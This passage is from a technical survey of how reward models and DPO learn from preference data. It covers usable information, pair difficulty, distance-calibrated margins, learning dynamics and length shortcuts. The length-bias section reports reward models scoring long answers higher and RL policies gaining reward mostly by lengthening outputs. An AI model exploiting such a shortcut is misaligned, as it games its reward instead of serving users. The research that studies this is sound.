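A loss has no obvious zero point. A dataset may have a low average loss because its inputs are informative or simply because one label is very common. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, remove the second effect. They give the example of an encrypted text. Encryption removes no information in the usual mathematical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but it makes the text useless to an ordinary language model. V-usable information counts only what a chosen family of models, V, can extract. It is the difference between two average losses,

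I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that a model in the family can reach on the labels Y without seeing the inputs, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest that it can reach with them. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Computing it takes two training runs, one with the real inputs and one with empty ones, followed by a test on held-out data.

The pointwise version, PVI, applies the same subtraction to one example:

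PVI(x → y) = −log₂ q_empty(y) + log₂ q(y|x).

Here q_empty(y) is the probability that the null model, which receives no input, gives the recorded label, and q(y|x) is the probability that the ordinary model gives it. If the order of the two responses is random, the null model's best prediction is 0.5 for either label, so the example pair's PVI is 1 + log₂(0.71), or about 0.51 bits.

When the null probability is 0.5, PVI equals 1 minus the validation loss in bits, so the two measures rank pairs in the same order if the same model supplies both. Zero is also a meaningful threshold for PVI, because a negative value means that the model ranks the pair against its label. This holds only for balanced pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a model can still correctly classify an example with negative PVI if its label is very common.

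The table shows these measures for the example pair and three variations. In the second column the model forgets the pair, in the third someone has swapped the label, and in the fourth the pair is nearly tied throughout.

| | Example pair | Margins in reverse order | Label swapped | Nearly tied pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margins | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.5, −0.7, −0.9 | 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
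| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Variability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Learned step | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Final validation loss (nats) | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| PVI (bits) | 0.51 | −0.15 | −0.79 | 0.07 |

### Whether different models find the same pairs hard

If difficulty is a real property of a pair, it should stay about the same across training runs. Gao and colleagues tested this on 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets of the data each, and recorded every pair's learned step in all 40 runs. The steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the pairs came in much the same order regardless of model, subset or random seed.

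The same experiment supports using validation loss as a substitute for the learned step. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93. Both averages are taken over many runs, which reduces random variation, so a single run would probably give a noisier ranking.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found less stability in some other data. On SNLI, a dataset where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between different models' PVI values was above 0.80. It was only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset that contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and has less usable information. Preference data also contain little usable information, which makes the consistent order in UltraFeedback more surprising. Gao and colleagues used much larger models, which may explain part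 of the difference.

A consistent order rules out chance but doesn't show why the late pairs are hard. All 40 runs learned from labels of the same origin, so a mislabeled pair would look hard in every run, and so would an exception to a common pattern. In one of the hardest pairs in another dataset, the task is to say whether a statement about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected response is "Yes", and the chosen one is a series of excited exclamations. In the easiest pairs of that dataset, the rejected response has the excited style, so any model that has learned to score this style lower will get the World Cup pair wrong. Gao and colleagues suspect that the pair is mislabeled, and also note that the chosen responses in the hardest pairs differ in style from those in the easiest.

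Difficulty also depends on the size of the model. Gao and colleagues count 64% of pairs as easy for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% as easy for a 14-billion-parameter one. They report that pairs that are easy for the smallest model are usually easy for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models too. Chance explains much of the overlap with the largest model, since a pair picked at random would have an 81% chance of being easy for it.

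### How much usable information preference datasets contain

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, used these ideas to examine whole preference datasets. Each of their tests measures how much information a small language model, T5-base, can extract from some part of the input. They treat amounts below 0.01 bits as zero. A model can extract at most 1 bit per pair when predicting which of two responses people preferred.

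SHP, a dataset of 385,000 preferences derived from Reddit upvotes, contained 0.117 bits of usable information per pair. A model that was 70% sure of every pair, and right 70% of the time, would extract about as much. SNLI contained 0.969 bits, out of a maximum of about 1.58 for its three labels. The researchers say that pairwise preferences are hard to learn and sometimes subjective.

Both reasons lower the figure, so a low figure doesn't show which one applies. Even a model that knew the true preference probability of every pair would extract only 0.007 bits per pair from pairs with 55% agreement, compared with 0.71 bits from pairs with 95% agreement. A dataset of pairs with 55% agreement would therefore fall below the 0.01-bit limit even for a model with nothing left to learn from it. The figure also depends on the model family. T5-base probably can't check most factual claims, so it may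 be unable to use a difference in accuracy that a larger model could use.

The most informative tests concern length. Given only the difference in word count between the two responses, T5-base extracted 0.066 bits from SHP, more than half of what it got from the full text. The text added 0.069 bits beyond length. When the researchers removed the length difference by repeating the shorter response until it was as long as the other, the model still extracted 0.031 bits. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, length alone gave 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079. Length therefore predicts Reddit upvotes better than it predicts the choices of paid raters, but it doesn't fully explain either.

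These amounts don't add up exactly. Length and text together give 0.135 bits on SHP, more than the 0.117 from the text alone. The text already contains its length, but stating the length explicitly makes that information easier for the model to use. In the opposite test, adding the length-equalised version to the original text lowered the figure from 0.117 to 0.104 bits. More input should never reduce usable information, so the estimates must be off by at least 0.013 bits, and results close to the 0.01 limit deserve little trust.

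Rare words gave only 0.006 bits on SHP as a whole, but they passed the test in some specialist forums, such as those for science and car questions. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, swear words helped to predict the label but were not enough on their own. Zhang and colleagues consider this a good outcome, because a dataset in which swear words alone determined the label would teach a crude idea of harm. In UltraFeedback, the non-English text contained only 0.0003 of the total 0.0247 bits, so the model learned almost nothing from the other languages.

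### Useful difference per unit of distance

A pair can also be hard to learn from because the difference that matters is buried among others. Two answers to a factual question may differ in correctness but also in tone, layout and length, and the training loss rewards the chosen response for all of these. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how concentrated the useful difference is. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

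DCRM = (σ(g) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1),

where g is the external reward gap, e is the number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained model assigns to them. With a gap of 0.9, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 20, DCRM is 0.0017. If the edit distance is 400 instead, it falls to 0.0005. The computation takes two passes through the scorer and two through the model, plus the edit distance.

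Huang and Goyal showed that changing only the labels can change a dataset's DCRM. They paired responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, then labelled the same pairs in two ways. In the first version, the response with the higher ArmoRM score was preferred. In the second, Gemma's response was always preferred because Gemma is the stronger model. Mistral's response had the higher ArmoRM score in about 30% of the pairs, so these pairs had negative gaps in the second version. The average gap was half that of the first version, and average DCRM was about 60% lower.

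Across many trained models, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the models' improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses. The correlations were 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for log-probability difference. Combining the three therefore predicts improvement only slightly better than log-probability difference alone, and DCRM accounts for about a third of the variation between models. Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs from every dataset. Only 36% to 45% of these differences were relevant and favoured the chosen response, so even in the best datasets, most of the differences named were ones a model should not learn.

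DCRM also depends on the scorer's scale. ArmoRM's average gaps in these datasets were between 0.01 and 0.04, and for gaps that small the numerator is almost a quarter of the gap. The ten reward models of Wang and colleagues gave a gap of 9.16 between the refusal and the singer's home address. At that size the numerator is close to its maximum of 0.5, so with such a scorer the ranking of clear pairs would depend mostly on the distances.

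A pair can have a high DCRM and still be hard. The two sentences about Schrödinger's cat differ in one word, so the distance between them is tiny, and their DCRM would be exceptionally high with any scorer that detects the error. But the pair is hard for a model that hasn't learned the physics.

### Telling a subtle pair from a mislabelled one

Swapping a label reverses the sign of the gap, so if a model correctly predicts which response people prefer, a mislabelled clear pair scores very differently from a close pair. For example, if the model's probabilities are exactly right, a pair with 95% agreement has a PVI of 0.93 bits when the label matches the majority and −3.32 bits when it doesn't. For a pair with 55% agreement, the values are 0.14 and −0.15 bits. The external reward gap, the implicit reward gap and validation loss also separate mislabelled clear pairs from close ones, as does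 mean confidence if the pair was held out.

Researchers who rank pairs by signed gap or loss and call every pair at the top "hard" fail to separate subtle pairs from mislabelled ones. DCRM also keeps the sign of the gap, but it shrinks the gap when the responses are far apart, so a mislabelled pair can score close to zero, as a subtle pair does. The learned step metric assigns the last step to both kinds of pair. Variability on a two-response Alignment Data Map can't identify wrong labels because it stays the same when the labels are swapped.

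Even the signed measures fail when the model lacks the knowledge to judge a pair. In the RM-Bench example, the reward model's scores made the two sentences about the cat look like a tie, and when the false sentence was longer, they made the pair look mislabeled. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the CoLA examples they list with the lowest PVI values are mislabeled, but the lowest value, −4.6 bits, belongs to "Wash you!", which the dataset rightly marks as ungrammatical.

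Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain high validation loss. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of a 7,000-pair dataset and trained on the result, but this did not prevent the decline in performance that the hard pairs had caused. They concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause. The experiment shows that most of these pairs were not simply mislabelled, but it can't show how many were, because reversing all the labels also corrupts every correct one.

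Scoring the pair with other models gives better evidence of whether the label is wrong or the pair is difficult. If a stronger model gives a positive gap where the first model gave a negative one, the label was probably right and the pair was too difficult for the first model. If several models trained on different data all give a strongly negative gap, the label is more likely to be wrong, although the models may share a bias towards length or style. If all of them give a gap near zero, this suggests that the two responses are close in quality.

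New votes can settle many of the remaining cases. If a pair has 95% agreement and a wrong label, three new raters will all contradict the label 86% of the time. If a pair has 55% agreement and its label matches the majority, all three will contradict the label only 9% of the time. At $0.67 per vote, three votes cost about $2 a pair, which is too much for a whole dataset but affordable for the pairs that the models flag. For pairs like the two sentences about the cat, new votes help only if the raters know the physics.

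## How the starting model's representations set the speed of learning

A reward model can learn two pairs at very different speeds even when their labels are equally reliable and it predicts the same margin for both. The loss sets the factor 1 − q, but each training step also depends on the gradient of the margin, which depends on how the network already represents the text. Before any preference training, a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers. A small change to the last layer can separate preferred from non-preferred examples if their representations are already far apart, but it does very little if they overlap.

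### A speed limit for indistinct preferences

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) analysed this effect for DPO on a deliberately simple task. The task uses Anthropic's Persona dataset, where each persona, such as "agreeableness" or "subscribes to Buddhism", has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement. The preferred answer is "Yes" if the statement fits the persona and "No" if it doesn't. Every preference pair therefore has the same two responses, and the model has to tell from the statement which one is preferred.

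Let g(x) be the representation of prompt x, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of g(x) over the fitting and the non-fitting statements. Preference distinguishability is the distance between these two averages, ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. In Llama-2-7B, this distance is larger for agreeableness than for belief in total utilitarianism.

The theory covers training of the last layer only. This layer has a row of weights for each token and multiplies it by g(x) to score that token as the next one. DPO moves the row for "Yes" by some amount Δw and the row for "No" by −Δw, so the predicted margin is 2β Δw·g(x) for a fitting statement and the negative of that for any other. At the start Δw is zero and every example has a weight of 0.5. Fitting statements pull Δw towards their representations, the others push it away from theirs, and the first step comes out as

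Δw = (βη/4)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where η is the learning rate. If the two averages coincide, the pushes cancel and nothing changes. The average margin then rises in proportion to Δw·(μ₊ − μ₋), which is proportional to the squared distance, so a preference with twice the distinguishability makes four times the initial progress.

For later steps, Im and Li prove an upper bound. Written in terms of β, it states that after t steps the last layer W has moved by at most

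‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6βηt ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

The bound holds with high probability if the representations stay fixed, the learning rate is small, and the two groups of statements are the same size. The statements' representations must also be independent draws with limited spread and without very heavy tails. Im and Li report that the conditions on averages and spread hold for Llama-2-7B.

The upper bound shows that an indistinct preference can't move the weights quickly, but not that a distinct one will, or that the weights will move in a useful direction. Those claims need two further theorems, and both are weak. The first concerns the direction of the decision boundary, measured by its cosine similarity to μ₊ − μ₋, where 1 means perfect alignment. If the spread is small enough, the similarity rises at least linearly for a limited number of steps, at a rate proportional to distinguishability. But the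 guaranteed rise is tiny. For 4,096 dimensions and a boundary that starts at a right angle to μ₊ − μ₋, the guaranteed similarity at the end of those steps is at most about 0.006.

According to the second theorem, accuracy is at least p% if p% of the statements lie far enough on the correct side of the ideal boundary. But the required distance is greater than the maximum length of any representation in the proof, so no statement can satisfy the condition as written. A more careful derivation might fix this. For now, only the formula for the first step and experiments support the claim that models learn distinct preferences quickly.

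### When preferences compete

Preference datasets mix many kinds of preference, and all of them share the same weights. Let bᵢ be the difference μ₊ − μ₋ for preference i. When a model trains on several preferences in equal amounts, the first step follows the average of these differences, b̄, and the gain for preference i is proportional to b̄·bᵢ. Im and Li divide this product by the lengths of b̄ and of the longest bᵢ, and call the result the priority level:

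Pᵢ = b̄·bᵢ / (‖b̄‖ × largest ‖bⱼ‖).

Two examples with two-dimensional representations show how it works.

| Mean differences b₁ and b₂ | Average b̄ | Gain for the first, b̄·b₁ | Gain for the second, b̄·b₂ | Priority levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.11 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.89 and −0.15 |

In the first row, the preferences don't interfere with each other, but the first gains nine times as much as the second because its mean difference is three times as long and the gain is proportional to the square of that length. In the second row, b₂ points partly against b₁, so the joint step makes the second preference worse, although training on it alone would have improved it.

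The damage in the second row is temporary. As the model fits the first preference, that preference's factor 1 − q shrinks and it changes the weights less. If each preference consisted only of its mean difference, the second would start to recover once the model gave the first a probability of about 65%. The model can eventually satisfy both, since a weight vector such as (1, 2) has a positive product with each difference. If the differences were (3, 0) and (−1, 0), no such vector would exist, and a model that trains only its last layer would keep getting the second preference wrong.

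*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) extends the analysis to generalisation and concludes that models do better on new examples, as well as in training, when types of preference interact less. Many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another only if the space has enough dimensions, and the paper suggests this is one reason larger models do better.

### The persona experiments

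To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on five personas. From least to most distinguishable, these were belief in average utilitarianism, willingness to build an AI with different goals, a liking for keeping options open, a desire not to have its memory erased, and Buddhism. When they trained only the last layer, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas. The weights moved by a roughly constant amount per step, which was larger for these personas.

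Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained all of the model's weights, a case the theory doesn't cover. They also found it in the loss on held-out statements and at values of β from 0.001 to 1. When they trained on two personas at once, the loss of the higher-priority persona fell much faster if the priority levels were far apart, but the two losses fell at almost the same rate if the levels were close. Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, gave similar results.

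Personas differ in more than their representations. People may find statements about kindness easier to classify than statements about utilitarianism, so the more distinguishable statements may also have clearer labels, and either could explain the faster learning. One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the representations. DPO moved the two groups of statements further apart and made each group more compact. Im and Li then reversed the labels and trained again, starting from either this model or the original. The loss fell considerably faster from the DPO-trained model, although the statements and labels were identical. Greater separation would explain this, but the DPO-trained model had also had practice at the task.

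The evidence is loss curves for a few personas, so it doesn't show how closely distinguishability predicts learning speed across the whole dataset. The task is also very different from ordinary reward modelling, because the model classified short statements with one-word answers, while a reward model has to compare two long responses to the same prompt. Im and Li warn that their findings may not apply to other alignment methods.

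### Pairs that the reference model already ranks wrongly

With longer responses, the reference model usually gives the two responses very different probabilities before preference training begins. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied what happens when it favours the rejected response. They define the reference log-ratio as

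c = log(π_ref(rejected) / π_ref(chosen)),

which is positive when the reference model finds the rejected response more probable. With this definition, DPO's predicted margin is

m = β [log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) + c].

The trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability only if the first term in the brackets is positive, which requires a margin above βc and a loss below −log σ(βc). If β is 0.1 and c is 10, the margin has to reach 1, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. If c is 50, the margin has to reach 5 and the loss has to fall to 0.007. A log-ratio of 50 doesn't necessarily mean that the reference model is badly wrong, because over 500 tokens it averages only 0.1 per token.

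For close pairs, even perfect training may not be enough. Chen and colleagues show that a model trained perfectly on the true preference probability p would have

π(chosen) / π(rejected) = π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

This reverses the reference model's ranking only if c is smaller than log(p / (1 − p)) / β. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 29 for a pair with 95% agreement and about 2 for a pair with 55%. A slight initial bias towards the wrong response is therefore enough to keep a close pair in the wrong order.

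Chen and colleagues measured the share of pairs on which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. They call this "ranking accuracy", but "likelihood accuracy" is less confusing because the usual ranking accuracy of a DPO model compares implicit rewards. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human comparisons, four public preference-trained models reached a likelihood accuracy of only 40% to 42%. Perfect training would have given a median of 93% to 99%, depending on the model. Length explains some of the shortfall, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and people often choose the longer response. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raised the figures to 53% or 54%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

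The researchers also tracked 1,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF while training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. When validation loss was lowest, the trained model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The pairs that stayed wrong were much longer than the easy ones, which tended to have less ambiguous labels. Two other models gave similar results, but all the training runs used the same dataset.

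DPO can still learn these preferences. The trained model starts identical to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of zero, whatever its log-ratio, and the loss initially gives all pairs equal weight. In the Pythia run, margins also rose on the pairs whose probabilities stayed in the wrong order. The implicit reward can therefore rank a pair correctly while the model remains more likely to write the rejected response.

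Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model couldn't produce a single correct route. A wrong initial ranking is thus a much bigger obstacle to changing what a model writes than to learning which response people prefer.

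### What changes with a reward head

A separate reward model computes its score as u·h, where u is the weight vector of an added linear layer, the reward head, and h is the representation of the whole prompt and response. Its loss has no reference log-ratio or other term tying this score to the probability of the response, so the reward model doesn't have to overcome the reference model's ranking.

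The starting representations still matter. If they stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of any other response by

η(1 − q) × h(other)·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

as Razin and colleagues derive. A response gains if its representation resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one. The arithmetic of priority levels carries over too, with bᵢ as the average of h(chosen) − h(rejected) over all pairs that express preference i. In this respect the persona task is closer to a reward model than to ordinary DPO. Since the answer is always "Yes" or "No", the difference between those two rows of weights acts as a reward head for the statements.

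In ordinary DPO, the update also depends on which tokens the responses have in common, so training that raises the implicit reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues showed this with persona prompts and eight handwritten responses, four that agreed with the statement in the prompt and four that disagreed. They trained implicit reward models and models with a reward head to prefer agreement, and both kinds ranked all the original responses correctly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the models with a reward head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward models ranked only about 2% correctly, which means they had learned the opposite preference for the new wording.

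The differences were smaller on real data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Reward heads did better on paraphrased and translated responses, while implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. DPO results are therefore a better guide to reward models when new responses resemble the training data in both wording and meaning.

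### The distance between two responses

Two responses to the same prompt can have nearly the same representation even when one is clearly better. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined what this does to reward models trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. For the reward head, the length of the gradient on a pair is exactly

(1 − q) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖.

For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound that is also proportional to this distance, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights.

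This distance is measured within a single pair, while preference distinguishability measures a difference between averages. If half of the pairs differ by (3, 0) and the other half by (−3, 0), the two responses in each pair are far apart, but the average difference is zero. The pairs' large gradients cancel, so the model learns nothing that applies to all of them.

A small distance between the representations of two responses slows learning in two ways. It makes the step smaller, and it reduces how much a given step changes the margin, because the margin is the product of the head's weights and the difference between the representations. With fixed representations, one step on a pair raises its own margin by η(1 − q) times the squared distance, so if one pair's responses are ten times closer together than another's, its margin grows a hundred times more slowly.

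Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by predicted margin, so that 1 − q was nearly equal within each group, and found that gradients still grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of them contrast a correct program with one that has a small bug. In one pair, two functions for finding a number's largest prime factor differ only in whether they test j or n for primality.

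NormBT, a proposed remedy, multiplies the loss on each pair by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. This removes one of the two penalties, so the model would learn a pair that is ten times closer ten times more slowly, instead of a hundred times. The method was tested on reward models trained from two small language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points across the four combinations of model and dataset, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Chat and safety scores changed less and sometimes fell. In a repeat with five random seeds and half of one dataset, the reasoning score rose by 5.2 points, with an uncertainty of about 2 points.

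These experiments are good evidence that distance affects what a reward model learns, since NormBT changes only the weight of each pair. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from distance. Ordinary gradient clipping, which limits very large steps, gave about half of NormBT's improvement on reasoning in the one setting where Xie and colleagues tried it. Without the running average that keeps the overall scale steady, NormBT did much worse than the standard loss. On the code questions in RM-Bench, accuracy was about 50% with either loss, so stronger updates don't help with every subtle error.

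NormBT also can't distinguish a subtle mistake from a difference that doesn't matter. Two interchangeable questions about running have similar representations, so NormBT multiplies the loss on the pair and amplifies the effect of whichever label it happens to have. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They removed pairs with equal ratings from their data, so their results may not hold for noisier datasets.

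A test by Shen and colleagues suggests that pairs of similar responses are less of a problem for larger reward models. They measured similarity with a separate sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and labeled pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 "high information". They then trained reward models on these pairs alone and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on the dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy for a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more.

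A larger model may represent a small change in wording more distinctly, which would fit this result. But the comparison is mild because a random sample also contains dissimilar pairs, which are much more common in UltraFeedback than in HH-RLHF. The similarity scores also come from the embedding model rather than the reward model, so they may miss distinctions that the reward model can already make.

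If starting representations matter this much, changing the starting model should change the result even with the same preference data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports large differences between reward models trained on the same small dataset from different language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares several versions of Llama 8B as starting points and finds that every version with prior instruction or preference training produced a better reward model than the raw base model. However, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier finding from the InstructGPT project that a raw and an instruction-tuned model with 6 billion parameters gave reward models of similar quality. Starting models also differ in knowledge, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of the distance between representations.

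## Shortcut features are learned first and their exceptions are memorised

A reward model learns quickly from any feature that differs widely between chosen and rejected responses, even one that had nothing to do with the raters' choices. If the accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be long, the model can lower its loss by giving long answers higher scores. Length is then a shortcut feature, because it is easy to detect and correlates with preference without being the reason for it. Formatting, a confident tone and the habits of a particular language model can also be shortcuts. A shortcut ranks most pairs correctly, and a large network can memorise the exceptions one at a time.

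### Why length gets ahead of accuracy

Consider a reward model with only two features, length and accuracy, and suppose that accuracy alone decides every choice. The chosen response is always the more accurate one, but only by 0.5 in the units that the network uses. Lengths differ much more. The chosen response is longer by 4 in 70% of the pairs and shorter by 4 in the other 30%. With weights w_L for length and w_A for accuracy, the predicted margin is

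m = ±4 w_L + 0.5 w_A,

where the plus sign applies when the chosen response is longer.

Both weights start at zero, so the model's error 1 − q is 0.5 on every pair. The average push on each weight is this error times the average difference in the feature:

length: 0.5 × (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4) = 0.8,
accuracy: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The length weight gets an update about three times as large as the accuracy weight does, although accuracy is the better predictor of which response is preferred. The difference is even larger in the margins, because the feature difference already scales each weight's update and the margin multiplies the weight by that difference again. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes a pair's margin by 0.32 through length and by 0.0125 through accuracy, a ratio of about 26. The table shows how training continues if every step uses all the pairs.

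| Step | Part of the margin from length | Part from accuracy | Margin when the chosen response is longer | Margin when it is shorter | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.31 | 70% |
| 11 | ±0.81 | 0.12 | 0.92 | −0.69 | 70% |
| 40 | ±0.72 | 0.39 | 1.11 | −0.33 | 70% |
| 200 | ±0.53 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 0.86 | 100% |

Length influences the score most after 11 steps, but the model ranks the exceptions in the wrong order until about step 73. With much longer training, length's contribution to the margin levels off at about 0.42, so the model still scores the longer of two equally accurate responses higher.

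Soon after the first few steps, the pairs that follow the length rule and the exceptions push the length weight in opposite directions with nearly equal force. There are fewer exceptions, so the model's error on each must be larger, about 2.3 times its error on a pair that follows the rule. A real network could reduce this error through many other features, such as a rare name or an odd phrase that occurs in only one pair. Raising the weight on such a feature corrects that pair and changes almost nothing else. The model has then memorised the exception, but it will still judge a new pair by length.

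The model eventually relies on accuracy here because accuracy is a perfectly reliable signal that it can detect. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), a study of a video-game agent, describes a case where a reward model seems to have kept relying on a shortcut. Reward models were trained on comparisons to prefer recordings in which the agent reached a particular jump pad. For the pad on the right, 84% of the successful recordings began at the same starting point. With more comparisons, the test accuracy of a reward model built on an untrained, random encoder fell to about 20%, far below chance. It had probably learned to prefer short recordings from that starting point. A reward model that used the agent's own trained encoder eventually reached 100%. The random encoder's results varied a lot, so this explanation is tentative, but the contrast suggests that shortcuts do the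 most harm when the starting representation barely captures the real reason for a choice.

### Length bias in three datasets

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with text in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Their subset of Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers labelled by upvotes. Their subset of RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies written by a language model, with instructions that made one reply better than the other.

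Always picking the longer response would match the label on 56% to 63% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. The reward models relied on length far more than you would expect from these percentages. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for the WebGPT model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

To see how this came about, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs, or passes over the data, and averaged each training pair's predicted margin over the second to fifth epochs, much as in dataset cartography. Most averages were close to zero, so the models had no firm prediction for most pairs. When the researchers grouped the pairs by average margin, the share in which the chosen response was the longer one rose steadily with the margin. The pairs that were easy for the models mostly followed the length rule. When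 the models were confidently wrong, it was overwhelmingly because they had favoured the longer response and the rater had chosen the shorter one.

These models resemble the two-feature model at around step 11. The analysis shows that length determined most of the large margins from the second epoch onwards. It doesn't prove that the models learned length first, because it left out the first epoch, where the margins were too noisy.

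One possible remedy is to balance the data by length. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for each size of length difference, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. They also tried adding pairs in which the rejected response came from a different prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
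| Accuracy of the standard reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy after adding mismatched responses | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, standard | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| The same after adding mismatched responses | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points and left the WebGPT model's accuracy close to chance, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. But the comparison is somewhat biased against balancing, because balancing also reduces the amount of training data. And if the test pairs still favour longer answers, a model that ignores length will score lower on them even if it judges everything else equally well.

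On Stack, the balanced reward model was less accurate than the standard one but more useful for training. A language model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 under the standard one, and simulated raters preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the balanced reward model only 44% of the time, and that reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. Better replies in RLCD may have other properties that correlate with length, and balancing would not remove them.

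Adding mismatched responses roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy. The responses in each added pair differ greatly in relevance to the prompt, but their difference in length is largely random. In the two-feature example, this is like making a useful feature vary more rather than making the shortcut vary less.

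Length bias also affects the language model trained on the reward model's scores. On WebGPT, 98% of the increase in reward during standard reinforcement learning came from longer outputs. A reward based only on closeness to a target length gave almost the same result as the learned reward model, with win rates against the starting model of 56% and 58% respectively.

A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, so moderate scaling doesn't solve the problem. The direction of the length bias depends on the data. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is often the harmless answer.

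### Comparing models that have and have not seen a pair

A large margin on a training pair can come from a general rule or from memory, and following the pair through a single training run can't separate the two. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated them by training many reward models on different subsets of the same data. They used counterfactual memorisation, a measure from earlier work on language models:

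memorisation = average of σ(m) over models that trained on the pair − average of σ(m) over models that did not.

Here σ(m) is the probability that a model gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the models that trained on a pair give the choice an average probability of 0.95 (the seen probability) and the others give it 0.30 (the unseen probability). The memorisation score is the difference, 0.65, and the models could hardly have got the pair right without seeing it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.05. But a pair with averages of 0.35 and 0.30 also scores 0.05, although no model gets it right, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyse the seen and unseen probabilities separately.

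They used two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people in 38 countries talked with language models and rated each response from 1 to 100, and these ratings give 57,900 pairs. Users began each conversation by comparing up to four responses from a pool of 21 models, and the winning model supplied the later responses. In the English part of Community Alignment, 770 users picked the best of four responses from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, and their choices give 137,000 pairs.

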